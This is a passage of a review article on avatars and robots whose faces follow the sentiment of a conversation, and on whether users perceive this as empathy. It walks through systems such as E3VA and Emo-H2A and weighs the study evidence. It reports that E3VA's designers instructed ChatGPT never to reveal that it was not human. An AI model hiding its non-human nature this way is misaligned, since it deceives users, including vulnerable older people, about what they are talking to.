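# Sentiment-Driven Avatar Expressions and Simulated Empathy: Are Users Helped?

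## What does it mean for an avatar to simulate empathy?

An embodied conversational agent is a computer program that holds conversations and has a visible face or body, usually an animated figure on a screen. A social robot is a conversational or companion agent with a physical body. In some of these agents the face follows the emotional tone of the conversation: software estimates from the text how positive or negative the user's words are, and the figure smiles, frowns or looks concerned in response. Designers hope that users will take the expression as empathy and feel better for it, and older people are among the users they have in mind. The animated figure often goes by the name "avatar". (In virtual reality research that word usually means a figure under a person's control, which is not the sense here.)

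Suppose an older woman tells an avatar that her sister can't visit this weekend. The avatar's brows rise and draw together, and it says, "I'm sorry. You were looking forward to seeing her." In a typical system, speech recognition turns her words into text, a classifier labels the text as negative and perhaps as "sad", the face displays a stored expression for "sad", and a language model writes the reply. But the woman may infer that the avatar understood why the visit mattered, that it is sorry for her, and perhaps that it will ask about her sister next week. Some of this could be true in a limited way, since a system can store what she said, but the avatar's expression is not evidence for any of it.

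*E3VA* (Barquero, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system much like this one. Its cartoon agent transcribes what the user says and sends the text to ChatGPT in two separate requests, one for a reply and one for the sentiment of the user's words. The sentiment selects one of seven faces (happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted or neutral), and a decay function then gradually returns the face to neutral. The program scores each message independently, so it cannot follow a user's mood over time. If the woman went on to say "oh well, never mind", the program would choose a face based on that sentence alone, without taking her earlier disappointment into account.

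### The terms

Sentiment analysis automatically estimates how positive or negative a text is, and sometimes adds an emotion label. There are two ways of describing emotion. One uses scales, most often valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Disappointment and rage are both low in valence, but rage is much higher in arousal. The other uses categories. Some theorists hold that people evolved a few basic emotions, usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sorrow and surprise, which is the E3VA list without "neutral". Theorists disagree about the number, and Picard, in *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found proposals ranging from two basic emotions to twenty. She thought engineers could proceed without settling the dispute, because a machine needs only a workable set of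 categories or scales.

The Facial Action Coding System, developed by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, breaks any facial expression into "action units", the visible movements that particular muscles produce. The avatar's brows in the example combine unit 1, which raises the inner brow, with unit 4, which lowers the brows and pulls them together. Both units are part of the standard expressions of sadness and fear, so the brows alone could be misread. Animators produce these movements with blendshapes, which are stored deformations of a 3D face, such as a raised lip corner. The software applies each blendshape with a weight from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full movement). Systems differ in how they convert a sentiment estimate into a set of weights.

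Affective empathy means sharing or responding to another person's feeling, while cognitive empathy means understanding their state of mind. In the exchange about the sister, the avatar's brows suggest affective empathy, and the sentence "You were looking forward to seeing her" suggests cognitive empathy. A face alone can convey little cognitive empathy, since the same sad look would suit a cancelled visit, a death or a lost football match. An agent with no face might therefore still seem understanding to users if its replies are good enough.

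Simulated empathy is behaviour that looks like empathy, whether or not the system feels anything. Perceived empathy is the user's judgement that the agent understands or shares their feelings, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Either can occur without the other, since users may not notice the concern a system displays, or may see sympathy that its designers never tried to build.

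Neither shows whether the machine has feelings. If a hundred users agree that an avatar "understood how I felt", we learn how those users perceived it. Picard's report distinguishes a person's emotional state from their emotional experience, which is what they consciously perceive of that state, and from their emotional expression, which is what they reveal to others. We can't observe another person's state directly, but we can infer it from their expression because states tend to produce expressions. In a system like E3VA, a designer has linked the avatar's expression to the user's words, with no state of the avatar's own in between, so the expression gives us no basis for that inference. User ratings also would not settle whether some other machine might have feelings.

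On average, users seem able to rate an artificial agent as empathetic without thinking there is much of a mind behind it. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies that compared people's responses to artificial agents with their responses to humans who performed equally well in the same role. Ratings of qualities such as rapport and empathy did not differ significantly between the two, but participants attributed clearly less agency, meaning the capacity for intentional action, to the artificial partner. The average participant was about 29 years old, so the results are a weak guide to how an 80-year-old woman would respond.

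### Affective computing and Kismet

Affective computing dates, as a research programme, from Picard's 1995 report, which defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". One of her examples was a computer piano teacher that could tell whether a pupil was interested, pleased or distressed, and would offer harder exercises or slow down accordingly. She used "recognising" an emotion to mean measuring outward behaviour that very probably went with it, since a computer had no more direct way to detect the emotion. The signals she had in mind were mostly bodily, such as facial expression, tone of voice, heart rate and skin conductance. An avatar that works from a transcript lacks these signals, so its classifier cannot distinguish "I'm fine" said in a shaking voice from "I'm fine" said calmly.

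In *Affective Computing*, Picard (1997) proposed that computers should recognise emotions, express them and in some cases "have" them. She put "have" in quotation marks herself and promised to explain carefully what she meant by it. MIT News' *Picard lecture explores computers' affective potential* reported that, at a lecture to mark the book's publication, she welcomed the sceptics and said she had been one herself a few years earlier.

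At the same institution, Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head with movable eyelids, brows, lips and ears. Kismet picked up emotional intent from a speaker's tone of voice, not from text, and answered in babble. Unlike E3VA, it had internal states that linked what it sensed to how its face moved. These included three "drives" (to engage people, to engage toys and to rest), each of which grew stronger until satisfied, and a set of "emotions" that depended partly on how the interaction was going. In *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, Breazeal (2003) set these words in a special typeface or in quotation marks to show that they named computational processes. A robot with an internal variable called "sorrow" has a more elaborate simulation than an avatar with a lookup table, but the variable does not show that the robot feels sorrow.

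Breazeal first examined whether people could read Kismet's facial expressions in isolation, and then whether the whole robot could engage people face to face. She also cited Takeuchi and Nagao, who added an expressive graphical face to a dialogue system in 1993. They found that the face helped new users get started, but that the benefit was less pronounced over time.

### Computers as social actors

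An avatar's expressions might comfort even users who know it is a cartoon. Much of the explanation comes from Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford in the 1990s. Their thesis, "computers are social actors", holds that people apply to machines the social rules they apply to each other. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) reported that even people with a lot of computer experience judged machines by rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". Later experiments found that users preferred computers that flattered them and, as *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* recounts, that users cooperated more with a computer of their own team colour. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) stresses that these effects appeared even in people who denied that a computer deserved social treatment, which suggests an automatic response. The thesis concerns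 only the user's behaviour. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) makes explicit that calling language models social actors does not imply that they are conscious.

The best-known experiment, from 1994, examined whether people are polite to computers. People tend to judge someone more kindly when that person is the one asking. A computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the tutor on that same computer, and ten others answered identical questions on an identical machine in another room. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings, 5.6 against 4.5 on the study's index, as though to spare its feelings.

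Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference between the groups (5.7 in both). She attributes the change to novelty, since a computer that behaved socially in any way was strange in the early 1990s and no longer is. If she is right, the effect could fade for chatbots and robots too. She also allows that participants may have been polite on both machines because they now assume all computers are connected.

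Despite the replication, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, treat the core of the thesis as still valid, with desktop computers as a possible exception. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that it will hold for chatbots because they are still new and give richer social cues than desktop computers. Other results point to limits. In *One size fits all?*, researchers took a test of small considerate choices towards human partners and applied it to robots. People treated the robots less considerately than they treated humans, even after the researchers adapted the task. Zhou and colleagues likewise found less prosocial behaviour towards agents. The safest version of the thesis is that people often respond socially to machines, but more weakly than to humans in some respects, and possibly less as the machines become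 familiar. It is therefore reasonable to expect some users to react to an avatar's concerned face as a sign of concern, but this does not establish how much it helps them.

### Three levels of benefit

An expressive avatar could succeed in three different ways:

1. The user notices the expression and recognises what it is meant to show.
2. The user likes the agent more, trusts it more or talks to it more.
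3. The user's loneliness, mood or health improves.

Success at one of these levels does not guarantee success at the next. A user may recognise concern on an avatar's face and still find it presumptuous, or eerie if the face is almost but not quite human. A user may also like the agent without getting any practical benefit from it. In *More Than Just a Pretty Face*, Cassell, Bickmore and colleagues summed up the early research on embodied agents by saying that users liked them and found them engaging, but that results on whether the agents helped people complete tasks were mixed. If anything, liking an agent is even less likely to reduce loneliness, because loneliness concerns a person's ties to other people and may take weeks or months to shift. The woman in the example could enjoy every chat with her avatar and miss her sister just as much. Even within the third level, a better mood after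 ten minutes is a different finding from less loneliness after three months.

The inference also fails in the other direction. Suppose a care home introduces an expressive companion and residents report less loneliness two months later. Without a control group, this pre–post change (the difference in one group before and after an intervention) does not show what caused the improvement. The residents may have barely noticed the face and instead enjoyed the conversation, or the weekly visits from the research assistant who checked the tablets.

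To attribute an effect to an avatar's expression, researchers need a test in which only the expression differs between conditions. The politeness experiment is a good model because the tutoring, questions and look of the screen were the same for everyone, and only the machine that presented the questions changed. For an avatar, researchers would randomly assign users to see an expressive or a neutral face, and keep the figure, voice and words the same. The words are hard to control because a language model writes a new reply each time. Researchers must either script the conversation, which makes it less natural, or run enough conversations for the differences in wording to average out.

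Many studies vary more than the avatar's expression. An avatar differs from a text-only chatbot in its expressions, its visible figure and often its voice. Comparing a companion with no companion measures the effect of everything that comes with it, including any extra attention participants get. A care home deciding whether to buy the device may want that last comparison, but it cannot show that the face contributed to any benefit. Even a fair test of an expressive face against a still one leaves open whether matching the expression to the sentiment matters or whether any movement would have the same effect. Testing that would require a third face that moves as much but at the wrong moments.

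The E3VA pilot doesn't establish whether an avatar's emotional expressions help users. Twelve people talked to the agent about their day and something difficult in their lives, then used it freely for ten minutes. They rated it 77.7 out of 100 for usability, where 68 is about average, and 3.8 out of 5 for engagement, and said they liked its expressiveness. Barquero and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for these scores. The scores could be due as much to ChatGPT's replies or the on-screen chat history as to the face, and they measure liking, not well-being. Testing a second group with the same agent, with the emotional blendshapes held at zero and the lip movements left on, would have helped separate the effect of the facial expressions from the rest.

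## How does a system turn text into a facial expression?

A chain of programs produces a sentiment-driven facial expression. The system converts the user's speech to text, estimates the sentiment of some part of the conversation, and chooses an emotion for the face to show. It then converts that emotion into weights that control the face, times the movement to fit the conversation, and returns the face to neutral. Designers make different choices at each step, so two agents with "emotionally responsive" faces may react to the same remark in opposite ways.

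### E3VA from microphone to face

E3VA, the cartoon agent from the previous section, carries out every step in a simple form. The figure plays a "thinking" animation while the system transcribes the user's words and waits for ChatGPT (3.5 Turbo) to answer two requests. For the sentiment request, Barquero and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to act as an expert analyst and return a mood with an intensity of 1 (slight), 2 (moderate) or 3 (very). For example, ChatGPT might label "My sister can't come this weekend" as "sad, 2".

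The researchers made the seven faces in advance by adjusting the figure's blendshapes through trial and error. They describe no rule for turning the intensity score into a stronger or weaker expression. E3VA's agent displays whatever emotion ChatGPT found in the user's message, with no separate step for choosing an emotional response. The expression starts to fade to neutral as soon as it appears. Meanwhile, a speech synthesiser reads out the reply, and the mouth moves with the volume of the audio. The screen shows the detected mood alongside the chat history, so the user can see how the program classified her words.

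In the request for the reply, Barquero and colleagues told ChatGPT to be a supportive friend, never to reveal that it was not human, and to convey emotions through text formatting, such as capital letters for anger. The reply and the mood label come from separate requests, so they may not match. For example, ChatGPT could write a cheerful suggestion while the face looks sad.

In the twelve-person pilot, which had no comparison condition, usability scores averaged 77.7 and ranged from 52.5 to 97.5. On the engagement questionnaire, participants rated the agent highest for being rewarding (4.16 out of 5) and attractive (4.08). They liked the thinking animation and the decay, and some wanted faster responses. The questionnaires did not measure perceived empathy or benefit.

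### The user's words or the agent's reply

E3VA bases its expression on what the user said, while many other systems base theirs on what the agent is about to say. People often confuse the two designs because both apply sentiment analysis to the conversation's text, but they can produce quite different faces. Suppose a user says "I'm furious with my sister", and the agent replies "That sounds hurtful." A classifier would label the user's sentence as anger and the reply as something closer to sadness.

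Park, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *The Effect of Empathic Expression Levels in Virtual Human Interaction*, used the reply-based design for one version of a virtual counsellor. A language model scored each of the counsellor's utterances for valence and arousal, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers tied points on the scale to descriptions, so that a valence of −0.5 meant discomfort and −0.8 meant sadness. Software then converted the two numbers into facial expressions, and the counsellor looked sad when it offered condolences. The user's words still mattered in this design, but only because they shaped the reply. (Another version of the counsellor also analysed video of the user's face, and the eldercare robot Ryan likewise combined scores from text and face.)

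*Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models* (Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier reply-based system. The robot, Furhat, is a head with a face projected onto it from behind. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the last two turns of the conversation and asked which emotion the robot would have after its own latest remark. To save time, they had the model answer with a single digit that stood for happy, sad, fear, anger, surprise or neutral. The robot then waited about a second before speaking again. This gave the label time to arrive and made the expression easier to notice, though the researchers conceded that the pause was perhaps unnatural.

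An avatar whose expression is based on its own reply has nothing to show until that reply exists, so its face stays blank while a user tells a long story, unless the system has another way of reacting. Basing the expression on the user's words lets the face respond while the user is still talking, but the software must then guess the sentiment from unfinished sentences.

Some recent robots use both designs. *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions* (Fujii, Wu and Minato, 2026) describes the android Nikola, which has soft silicone skin and 29 air-powered actuators that move its face. While the user speaks, one AI model estimates valence and arousal and updates Nikola's expression. When Nikola answers, another model chooses the expression together with the words. Both models receive the user's audio directly, so tone of voice can in principle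 affect the result. They also receive the conversation history.

*Xpress* (Antony, Stiber and Huang, 2025) divides the work in a similar way for a robot that asks users about their day. As the user talks, the software splits the transcript into five-word chunks. After each chunk, a language model either picks a new expression or leaves the face as it is. A larger model writes the robot's reply and picks an expression to go with it.

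### Mirroring and compassionate response

A system that reads the user's words still needs a rule for what the agent should show. Under a mirroring rule, the agent shows the same emotion as the user, while under a compassionate rule it shows concern at the user's distress without copying it. The difference is small when the user is sad, because sad and concerned faces look much alike, but much larger when the user is angry.

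Barquero and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary customer, Jenna, who contacts a chatbot with a face about an unrecognised charge on her credit card. The chatbot gives generic answers, and she becomes more frustrated. The researchers offer E3VA as a remedy for this kind of failure. But if ChatGPT labelled Jenna's message "angry", E3VA would show her an angry face, and she might think the agent was angry at the bank on her behalf or annoyed with her. A sentence such as "They had no right to charge you" could make clear who the anger was aimed at, but E3VA does not coordinate the face with the words.

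People in conversation do not usually copy anger either. *Facial mimicry in its social setting* (Seibt, Mühlberger and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments on how people's faces respond to other faces. In one, pairs of people talked about an episode that had made them angry, and they copied each other's smiles but not their frowns. In another, experimenters smiled or frowned at strangers in shopping malls. About half of the smiles were returned, but hardly anyone returned a frown. Electrodes do pick up slight frowning when people look at photographs of angry faces, but that is outside conversation. One explanation is that smiles, and to some extent sad and fearful faces, invite closeness, whereas frowns do not. *Emotional Mimicry in Social Context* gives a similar account, in which people mimic an emotion only when they can read it as friendly and copying it would strengthen the bond.

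Designers who favour mirroring can cite experiments in which people preferred agents that copied them, but in some of these the agents copied movements, not emotions. In a well-known experiment by Bailenson and Yee, an agent in virtual reality subtly repeated the user's head movements, and users rated it more positively than an agent that did not. This result doesn't support returning a user's anger, because a copied scowl means much more than a copied tilt of the head. According to *Listening and Mirroring* (2026), it is also unclear whether the benefits of mimicry extend to perceived empathy or are limited to a general sense of connection.

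In the qualitative study *Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots* (2020), users said they expected chatbots to echo their happiness. When they felt bad, they wanted attention and support instead of having their mood echoed.

*Modeling Parallel and Reactive Empathy in Virtual Agents* (McQuiggan, Robison and colleagues, 2008) describes an early experiment in which neither mirroring players' feelings nor trying to improve them worked better overall. In the study, 35 college students played a mystery game in which the characters asked how they felt. Some characters mirrored the answer in words ("I feel frustrated by this as well"). Others gave a "reactive" response meant to improve the player's mood ("I really feel that you can get it!"). Players then rated how much the response had helped. The well-rated responses were split about evenly between the two styles, and roughly half of all responses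 got poor ratings. The paper suggests that a frustrated player might sometimes need a hint about the puzzle more than any display of emotion. Jenna, likewise, probably needs to know how to dispute the charge more than she needs a display of emotion.

A rule that calls for compassion also needs a suitable facial expression. E3VA has no expression for concern, so its closest option is "sad". Xpress has more expressions, including concern, calm and interest, but one participant still found that when the conversation turned to something depressing, the robot "would feel sad but not empathetic".

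### Emotion tags with an intensity setting

In some newer systems, the language model labels its own reply as it writes it, so no separate sentiment request is needed. *An AI-Driven Virtual Patient for Breaking Bad News* (Hauck, Schell and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual reality patient built so that doctors could practise delivering a cancer diagnosis. The model writes what the patient says and adds an emotion tag such as "sadness" or "fear". A speech synthesiser produces the voice, and the software sends the audio and the tag to Audio2Face, an NVIDIA program that animates a 3D face from sound. Audio2Face converts the tag into target blendshape weights and blends them with the lip movements. According to *Audio2Face-3D* (2025), it can do this in real time as the audio arrives. This patient is meant to show its own distress rather than empathy, but the same technique would work for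 an empathetic companion.

The tag determines which emotion appears, and a separate setting from 0 to 1 determines how strongly. Hauck and colleagues found that below 0.6 the patient's face was nearly static and hard to tell from neutral, so a designer who chose 0.3 for mild sadness would get almost no visible expression.

The researchers then compared strengths of 0.6 and 1.0 with seven experienced clinicians, each of whom met both versions of the patient. Average realism ratings were identical (5.26), and the stronger face scored only slightly higher for emotional expression (5.11 against 4.82). Only one clinician reported noticing a difference between the faces. Another remarked that, apart from blinking, the patient had "no facial expression and no body language". Several said that the emotion came across through the wording and the voice. The two versions used slightly different scripts,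 so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the face, and seven people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that people absorbed in a difficult conversation can miss a difference that is obvious to a designer who sees the two faces side by side.

Audio2Face can also estimate emotion from the sound of the voice, without a tag. NVIDIA's *Audio2Face-3D NIM Container Deployment and Configuration Guide* lists a value for each of several emotions, including joy, grief and pain, and settings for how strongly and smoothly they appear. Another setting limits how many emotions the face can combine. NVIDIA's *Parameter Tuning Guide* explains that if the limit is two, the program keeps the two strongest emotions and sets the rest to zero.

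### Emo-H2A and the language model's hidden states

*Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) controls a robot's face without using emotion labels. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far and from which the model derives the next token. Emo-H2A calculates an emotion from each hidden state and moves the robot's face to match, so this reply-based system can change the expression while the model is still writing.

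To do this, the researchers needed to know which directions in the model's numerical space correspond to valence and arousal. A language model stores a vector (another list of numbers, as long as the hidden state) for every token it can produce. The researchers started from a lexicon in which people had rated thousands of words for emotion. They took the fifty most pleasant words and the fifty most unpleasant ones, and averaged the vectors of each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction that runs from unpleasant to pleasant:

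v = (p − n) / ‖p − n‖

Here p is the average vector of the pleasant words, n is the average vector of the unpleasant words, and dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. The same procedure with exciting and calm words produces an arousal axis. The method doesn't require training a classifier or altering the language model. Liu and colleagues tested the axes on other words from the lexicon. For the small model that ran their robot, the words' positions had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.84 on the valence axis and 0.67 on the arousal axis (1 would be perfect agreement).

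During a conversation, the system takes the hidden state h at each token, scales it to length 1, and measures how far it points along each axis:

valence = s × (v · h / ‖h‖) + b

The dot product is large when the hidden state points towards the pleasant end and negative when it points the other way. The constants s and b, which the researchers fixed in advance, rescale the result, and the program limits values to the range from −1 to 1. The steps from the projection to the smoothed facial command take only 0.7 milliseconds per token, not counting the language model's own computation.

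The result is a point on a map with valence on one axis and arousal on the other. The map also has thirteen fixed points, called prototypes, each assigned one of seven basic expressions. The system blends these expressions, weighting each prototype in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its distance from the point.

Suppose a simplified system has only two prototypes, sadness and neutral. The sentence "You were looking forward to seeing her" gets a valence of −0.5 (unpleasant) and an arousal of −0.3 (fairly calm). Sadness is at (−0.7, −0.4) and neutral at (0, 0).

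| Prototype | Squared distance | 1 ÷ squared distance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05 | 20.00 | 0.87 |
| Neutral | 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34 | 2.94 | 0.13 |

The face is therefore 87% sad and 13% neutral. Squaring the distances gives the nearest prototype more weight; with plain distances, sadness would get only 72%. If the full sad expression raises the inner brows to 0.8 and the neutral one leaves them at 0, the blended expression raises them to 0.87 × 0.8, or about 0.70. That number would be a blendshape weight on an animated avatar, or a motor position on the robot, which has 29 motors in its face.

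The face must also relax again. Suppose that once the sentence is over, the sadness weight halves every second and neutral makes up the difference. Sadness falls from 0.87 to 0.44 after one second, 0.22 after two and 0.11 after three, by which time the brows have sunk from 0.70 to about 0.09. A much shorter half-life would make the expression look like a twitch, while a half-life of ten seconds would leave the agent looking sorrowful after the conversation had changed subject. Among existing systems, Emo-H2A smooths the stream of commands so that the face does not jerk at every token. NVIDIA sets all emotions to zero at the end of an audio clip and adds a second and a half of silence, which gives the mouth time to close.

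Valence and arousal leave out some distinctions that matter in a conversation. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so they lie close together on the map, although an angry face and a frightened one mean very different things to a viewer. Emo-H2A also computes dominance, the degree to which someone feels in control, which could help separate the two. Liu and colleagues did not use it for the face, partly because people rating faces agree less about dominance than about valence or arousal.

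### One label for a whole reply

Many systems wait for the finished reply and give it a single emotion label. Suppose the avatar tells the woman, "I'm sorry. You were looking forward to seeing her. Shall we ring her now and pick another weekend?" The reply opens with sympathy and ends with encouragement. If the label is "sad", the avatar looks sorrowful while it proposes a cheerful phone call, and if the label is "happy", it smiles as it says "I'm sorry." A single numerical score works no better, because if the opening has a valence of −0.6 and the ending +0.5, the average is −0.05 and the face barely moves.

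Nikola's software chooses a separate expression for each sentence where the emotion changes. Xpress shows the chosen expression for the first three seconds of the reply and then returns to neutral, which would suit the apology but leave the suggestion without any expression. Emo-H2A can change the expression in the middle of a sentence.

Liu and colleagues measured how well the robot's face followed Emo-H2A's commands. The robot acted out twenty replies in front of a camera, and separate software estimated valence and arousal from the video. When Emo-H2A commanded a clear shift, the face moved in the right direction 87.5% of the time for valence and 69.6% for arousal. The researchers also ran the methods of Mishra and colleagues and of Antony and colleagues on the same replies, and neither scored above the 50% expected by chance on valence.

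The comparison favours Emo-H2A, however, because the researchers scored every method against Emo-H2A's own commands. The other methods never received those commands, and a face that holds one expression for a whole reply could hardly have followed them. The 87.5% therefore measures how well the robot's motors carried out the system's instructions, not whether those instructions suited the text.

A study with twenty people comes closer to that question. Participants read a sentence and then watched silent video of the robot's face. In one task, they correctly named the expression 85.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for expressions the researchers had tuned by hand. In the other, the sentence contained a change of emotion, and participants chose the video that matched it best. They picked Emo-H2A in 83.5% of trials, a version with the same movements in shuffled order in 11.5%, and a fixed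 expression in 5%. The shuffled version moved as much as the original, so the amount of movement alone can't explain their preference. But participants only watched the robot and were told to look for a match, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice the match during a conversation or feel understood because of it.

Emo-H2A was also much faster, with the face first moving after 0.96 seconds, compared with roughly 10 to 26 seconds for methods that waited for the whole reply and then asked for a label. Those waits were long partly because the system ran on a small computer inside the robot with no graphics card. A faster machine would complete the reply sooner and shrink the gap. The timings also leave out speech synthesis, and Emo-H2A does not yet coordinate its expressions with audible speech. Coordinating them will be hard because the same motors have to shape the mouth for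 both smiles and vowels.

### Sarcasm, understatement and delay

If the woman hears that her sister has cancelled and says "Oh, wonderful," a program that analyzes only those words will classify them as positive. A mirroring avatar would then smile at her disappointment. E3VA can make this error because its sentiment request contains only the latest message.

The language model's hidden states do reflect sarcasm when the text spells out what went wrong. Liu and colleagues put each of 200 positive remarks after a description of either a bad situation or a good one. The model's valence reading for the same remark was 0.19 lower after the bad situation. In about four cases out of five, the sarcastic remark scored nearly the same as an openly negative one. But 0.19 is only about a tenth of the scale, which may not be enough to change the expression. And since Emo-H2A's face follows the reply,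 the woman would see concern only if the language model also wrote a concerned answer.

Understatement may be harder to catch, because nothing in it clashes with the situation. "It's been a bit quiet since Harold went" could come from a recent widow or from someone whose lodger has moved out. The words are mild, so a classifier might well return "neutral" or "sad, 1" for both. Some sentiment analysis errors are also linked to age. A system can also show too much emotion. One Xpress user said that the robot showed "a lot of emotion" over the question of what they had eaten. A smile at a bereavement does more harm than a blank look at good news, so a cautious designer might keep the face close to neutral, or mildly attentive, whenever the estimate is uncertain.

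Even a correct expression can come at the wrong time. In E3VA, ChatGPT sometimes took longer than a few seconds to answer. By then the woman might have moved on to a joke, and the avatar would seem to be responding to it with sorrow. An Xpress user who thought the expressions fitted about 80% of the time blamed lag for the rest. But a fast reaction can also seem wrong. Another user got a frown after mentioning going to bed late, then a smile after mentioning feeling energetic, and found the reactions "a bit too timely". To avoid such rapid changes, Fujii and colleagues made Nikola wait at least two seconds between expressions while it listens. Liu and colleagues plan to add a stage to Emo-H2A that can soften, hold back or switch off an expression, since people often do not show a feeling the moment they have it.

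## Do users see these expressions as empathy?

An avatar may show a fitting expression at the right moment and still not seem empathetic. The user may not notice the expression, or may treat it as decoration. Park and colleagues tested how much an expression contributes by varying the face of the virtual counsellor from the previous section.

### One counsellor with three faces

Seventy university students and staff took part, each assigned at random to one of three counsellors. The first kept a neutral face. The second had a text-driven face, which followed the sentiment of the counsellor's own replies. The third also analysed video of the participant's face and combined the result with the sentiment of the conversation. After ten minutes of practice, participants talked to their counsellor for 15 minutes about romantic relationships and then rated 16 statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

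| Rating | Text-driven face against neutral | Video-informed face against neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Affective empathy | Higher (p < .10) | Higher (p < .001) |
| Cognitive empathy | No significant difference | No significant difference (p = .111) |
| Naturalness of facial movement | No significant difference | Higher (p < .05) |
| Appropriateness of expression | Higher (p < .10) | Higher (p < .10) |

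A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the faces had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below .05. The text-driven face did not meet that standard on any of these ratings. Park and colleagues call a p-value below .10 "marginal", a lenient threshold for a study with 16 ratings. If the faces made no difference and the ratings were independent of each other, one or two of the 16 would fall below .10 by chance. Park and colleagues mention an adjustment for comparing three groups but not for the number of ratings. Adjusting for 16 ratings would lower the .05 threshold to about .003 (.05 ÷ 16). The video-informed face's result on affective empathy would meet that threshold, but the text-driven face's result would not.

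The weak result also doesn't show that a text-driven face has no effect, because the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Each group had only 23 or 24 people. Park and colleagues chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.4, which they describe as medium but which is large by the usual convention for this kind of test.

It is also unclear what "affective empathy" meant in this experiment. The text of the paper describes it as intimacy, liking and emotional connection. The graph of the same result has the label "perceived emotional similarity", which fits a different statement on the questionnaire: "I felt that the virtual human experienced emotions similar to mine." Someone could feel close to a counsellor because it is attractive or good company, without thinking that it shares their feelings. Emotional similarity, meanwhile, is exactly what a mirroring face displays, so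 agreement with that statement may show only that participants noticed the mirroring. (Another statement, "I felt empathy toward the virtual human", asks about the user's empathy for the agent.)

The researchers suggest that cognitive empathy did not differ because it depends on the wording, which they held constant. This is plausible, but a language model wrote the replies during each conversation, so probably only the instructions for how the counsellor should talk stayed constant, not the exact words. A p-value of .111 in a small study also does not prove that the face had no effect on whether people felt understood.

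The video-informed face may have done better because it responded to the participants' own expressions, or just because it moved more or moved while they were talking. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't include a face that moved as much but at the wrong moments.

### Matching and mismatched expressions

Mishra and colleagues had already tested a robot that showed the wrong emotion. In their 2023 experiment, people discussed pictures with Furhat, the robot head with a projected face, and sorted them from least to most positive. Everyone played three games. In one, Furhat showed the emotion that GPT-3.5 had chosen for it. In another, it showed the opposite, smiling when the model had chosen sadness or fear and looking sad when the model had chosen happiness. In the third, it showed no expression. The voice and other movements stayed the same, so the comparison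 isolates the effect of facial expression.

Of the 43 people in the analysis, 23 preferred the game with matching expressions, 15 the game with no expressions and 3 the game with opposite expressions, while 2 could not decide. Matching expressions scored clearly higher than either alternative on four questionnaire statements about what the robot understood and felt, such as "The robot was able to understand and share my feelings." On four other statements, about how much people enjoyed the conversation and felt comfortable in it, matching expressions did no better than a blank face (p = .305), and opposite expressions did worse than both. Opposite expressions therefore lowered enjoyment and comfort more than matching ones raised them, which supports keeping an avatar's face near neutral when its sentiment estimate is uncertain.

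The main analysis treated each answer as if it came from a different person, although each participant gave four answers per group of statements in each game. This can make a result look more certain than it is. A second analysis accounted for repeated answers from the same person and produced the same ranking, but it pooled all twelve statements instead of analyzing each group separately.

Participants also sorted the pictures more accurately when the expressions matched. Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence that appropriate expressions improve collaboration. A simpler explanation is that when the robot looked sad about a picture, participants could tell where the picture belonged.

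The researchers tried to make the robot's face noticeable. They set every expression to full strength, dimmed the pictures while the robot talked about them, and told participants to observe the robot's behaviour. Three people still looked only at the touchscreen and reported seeing nothing on the robot's face in any game. Mishra and colleagues left them out of the analysis because they had not followed the instructions. Excluding them makes sense when testing whether people can interpret the expressions, but someone who chats to an avatar while making tea may behave more like those three than like the other 43.

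Some people found meaning in the mismatched expressions. When the robot smiled at a sad picture, one player decided it was "so sad that it was covering it by smiling" and added, "I do the same." Others read the smile as sarcasm. Users who already believe an agent has feelings can apparently explain away many errors, so their ratings are a poor measure of whether the software chose the right expression.

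*When Words and Bodies Disagree* (2026) describes a related test in which viewers watched videos of a virtual human whose positive or negative words either matched its body language or didn't. Viewers gave positive words an average positivity rating of 4.21 when the body language was also positive and 3.79 when it was negative. So mismatched body language may change how positive the words themselves seem. But the viewers were judging what the virtual human felt, and it was not responding to them, so the result is only weak evidence about whether they would have felt understood.

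### An avatar guided by brain and body signals

Text is only one source of information about a user's feelings. Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Empathetic Conversational Agents*, used bodily signals instead. At the University of Auckland, 23 students and staff aged 21 to 44 wore an electrode cap that recorded brain activity and sensors that recorded pulse and skin conductance. Every five seconds, the software took the last 20 seconds of data and estimated whether the person's valence and arousal were high or low. It combined the estimates from the three signals, giving pulse and skin conductance twice the weight of brain activity for arousal and all three equal weight for valence. An avatar of a young woman then mirrored the result:

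| Arousal | Valence | Avatar's expression |
|---|---|---|
| High | Pleasant | Strong happiness |
| High | Unpleasant | Anger or fear |
| Low | Pleasant | Slight happiness |
| Low | Unpleasant | Sadness |

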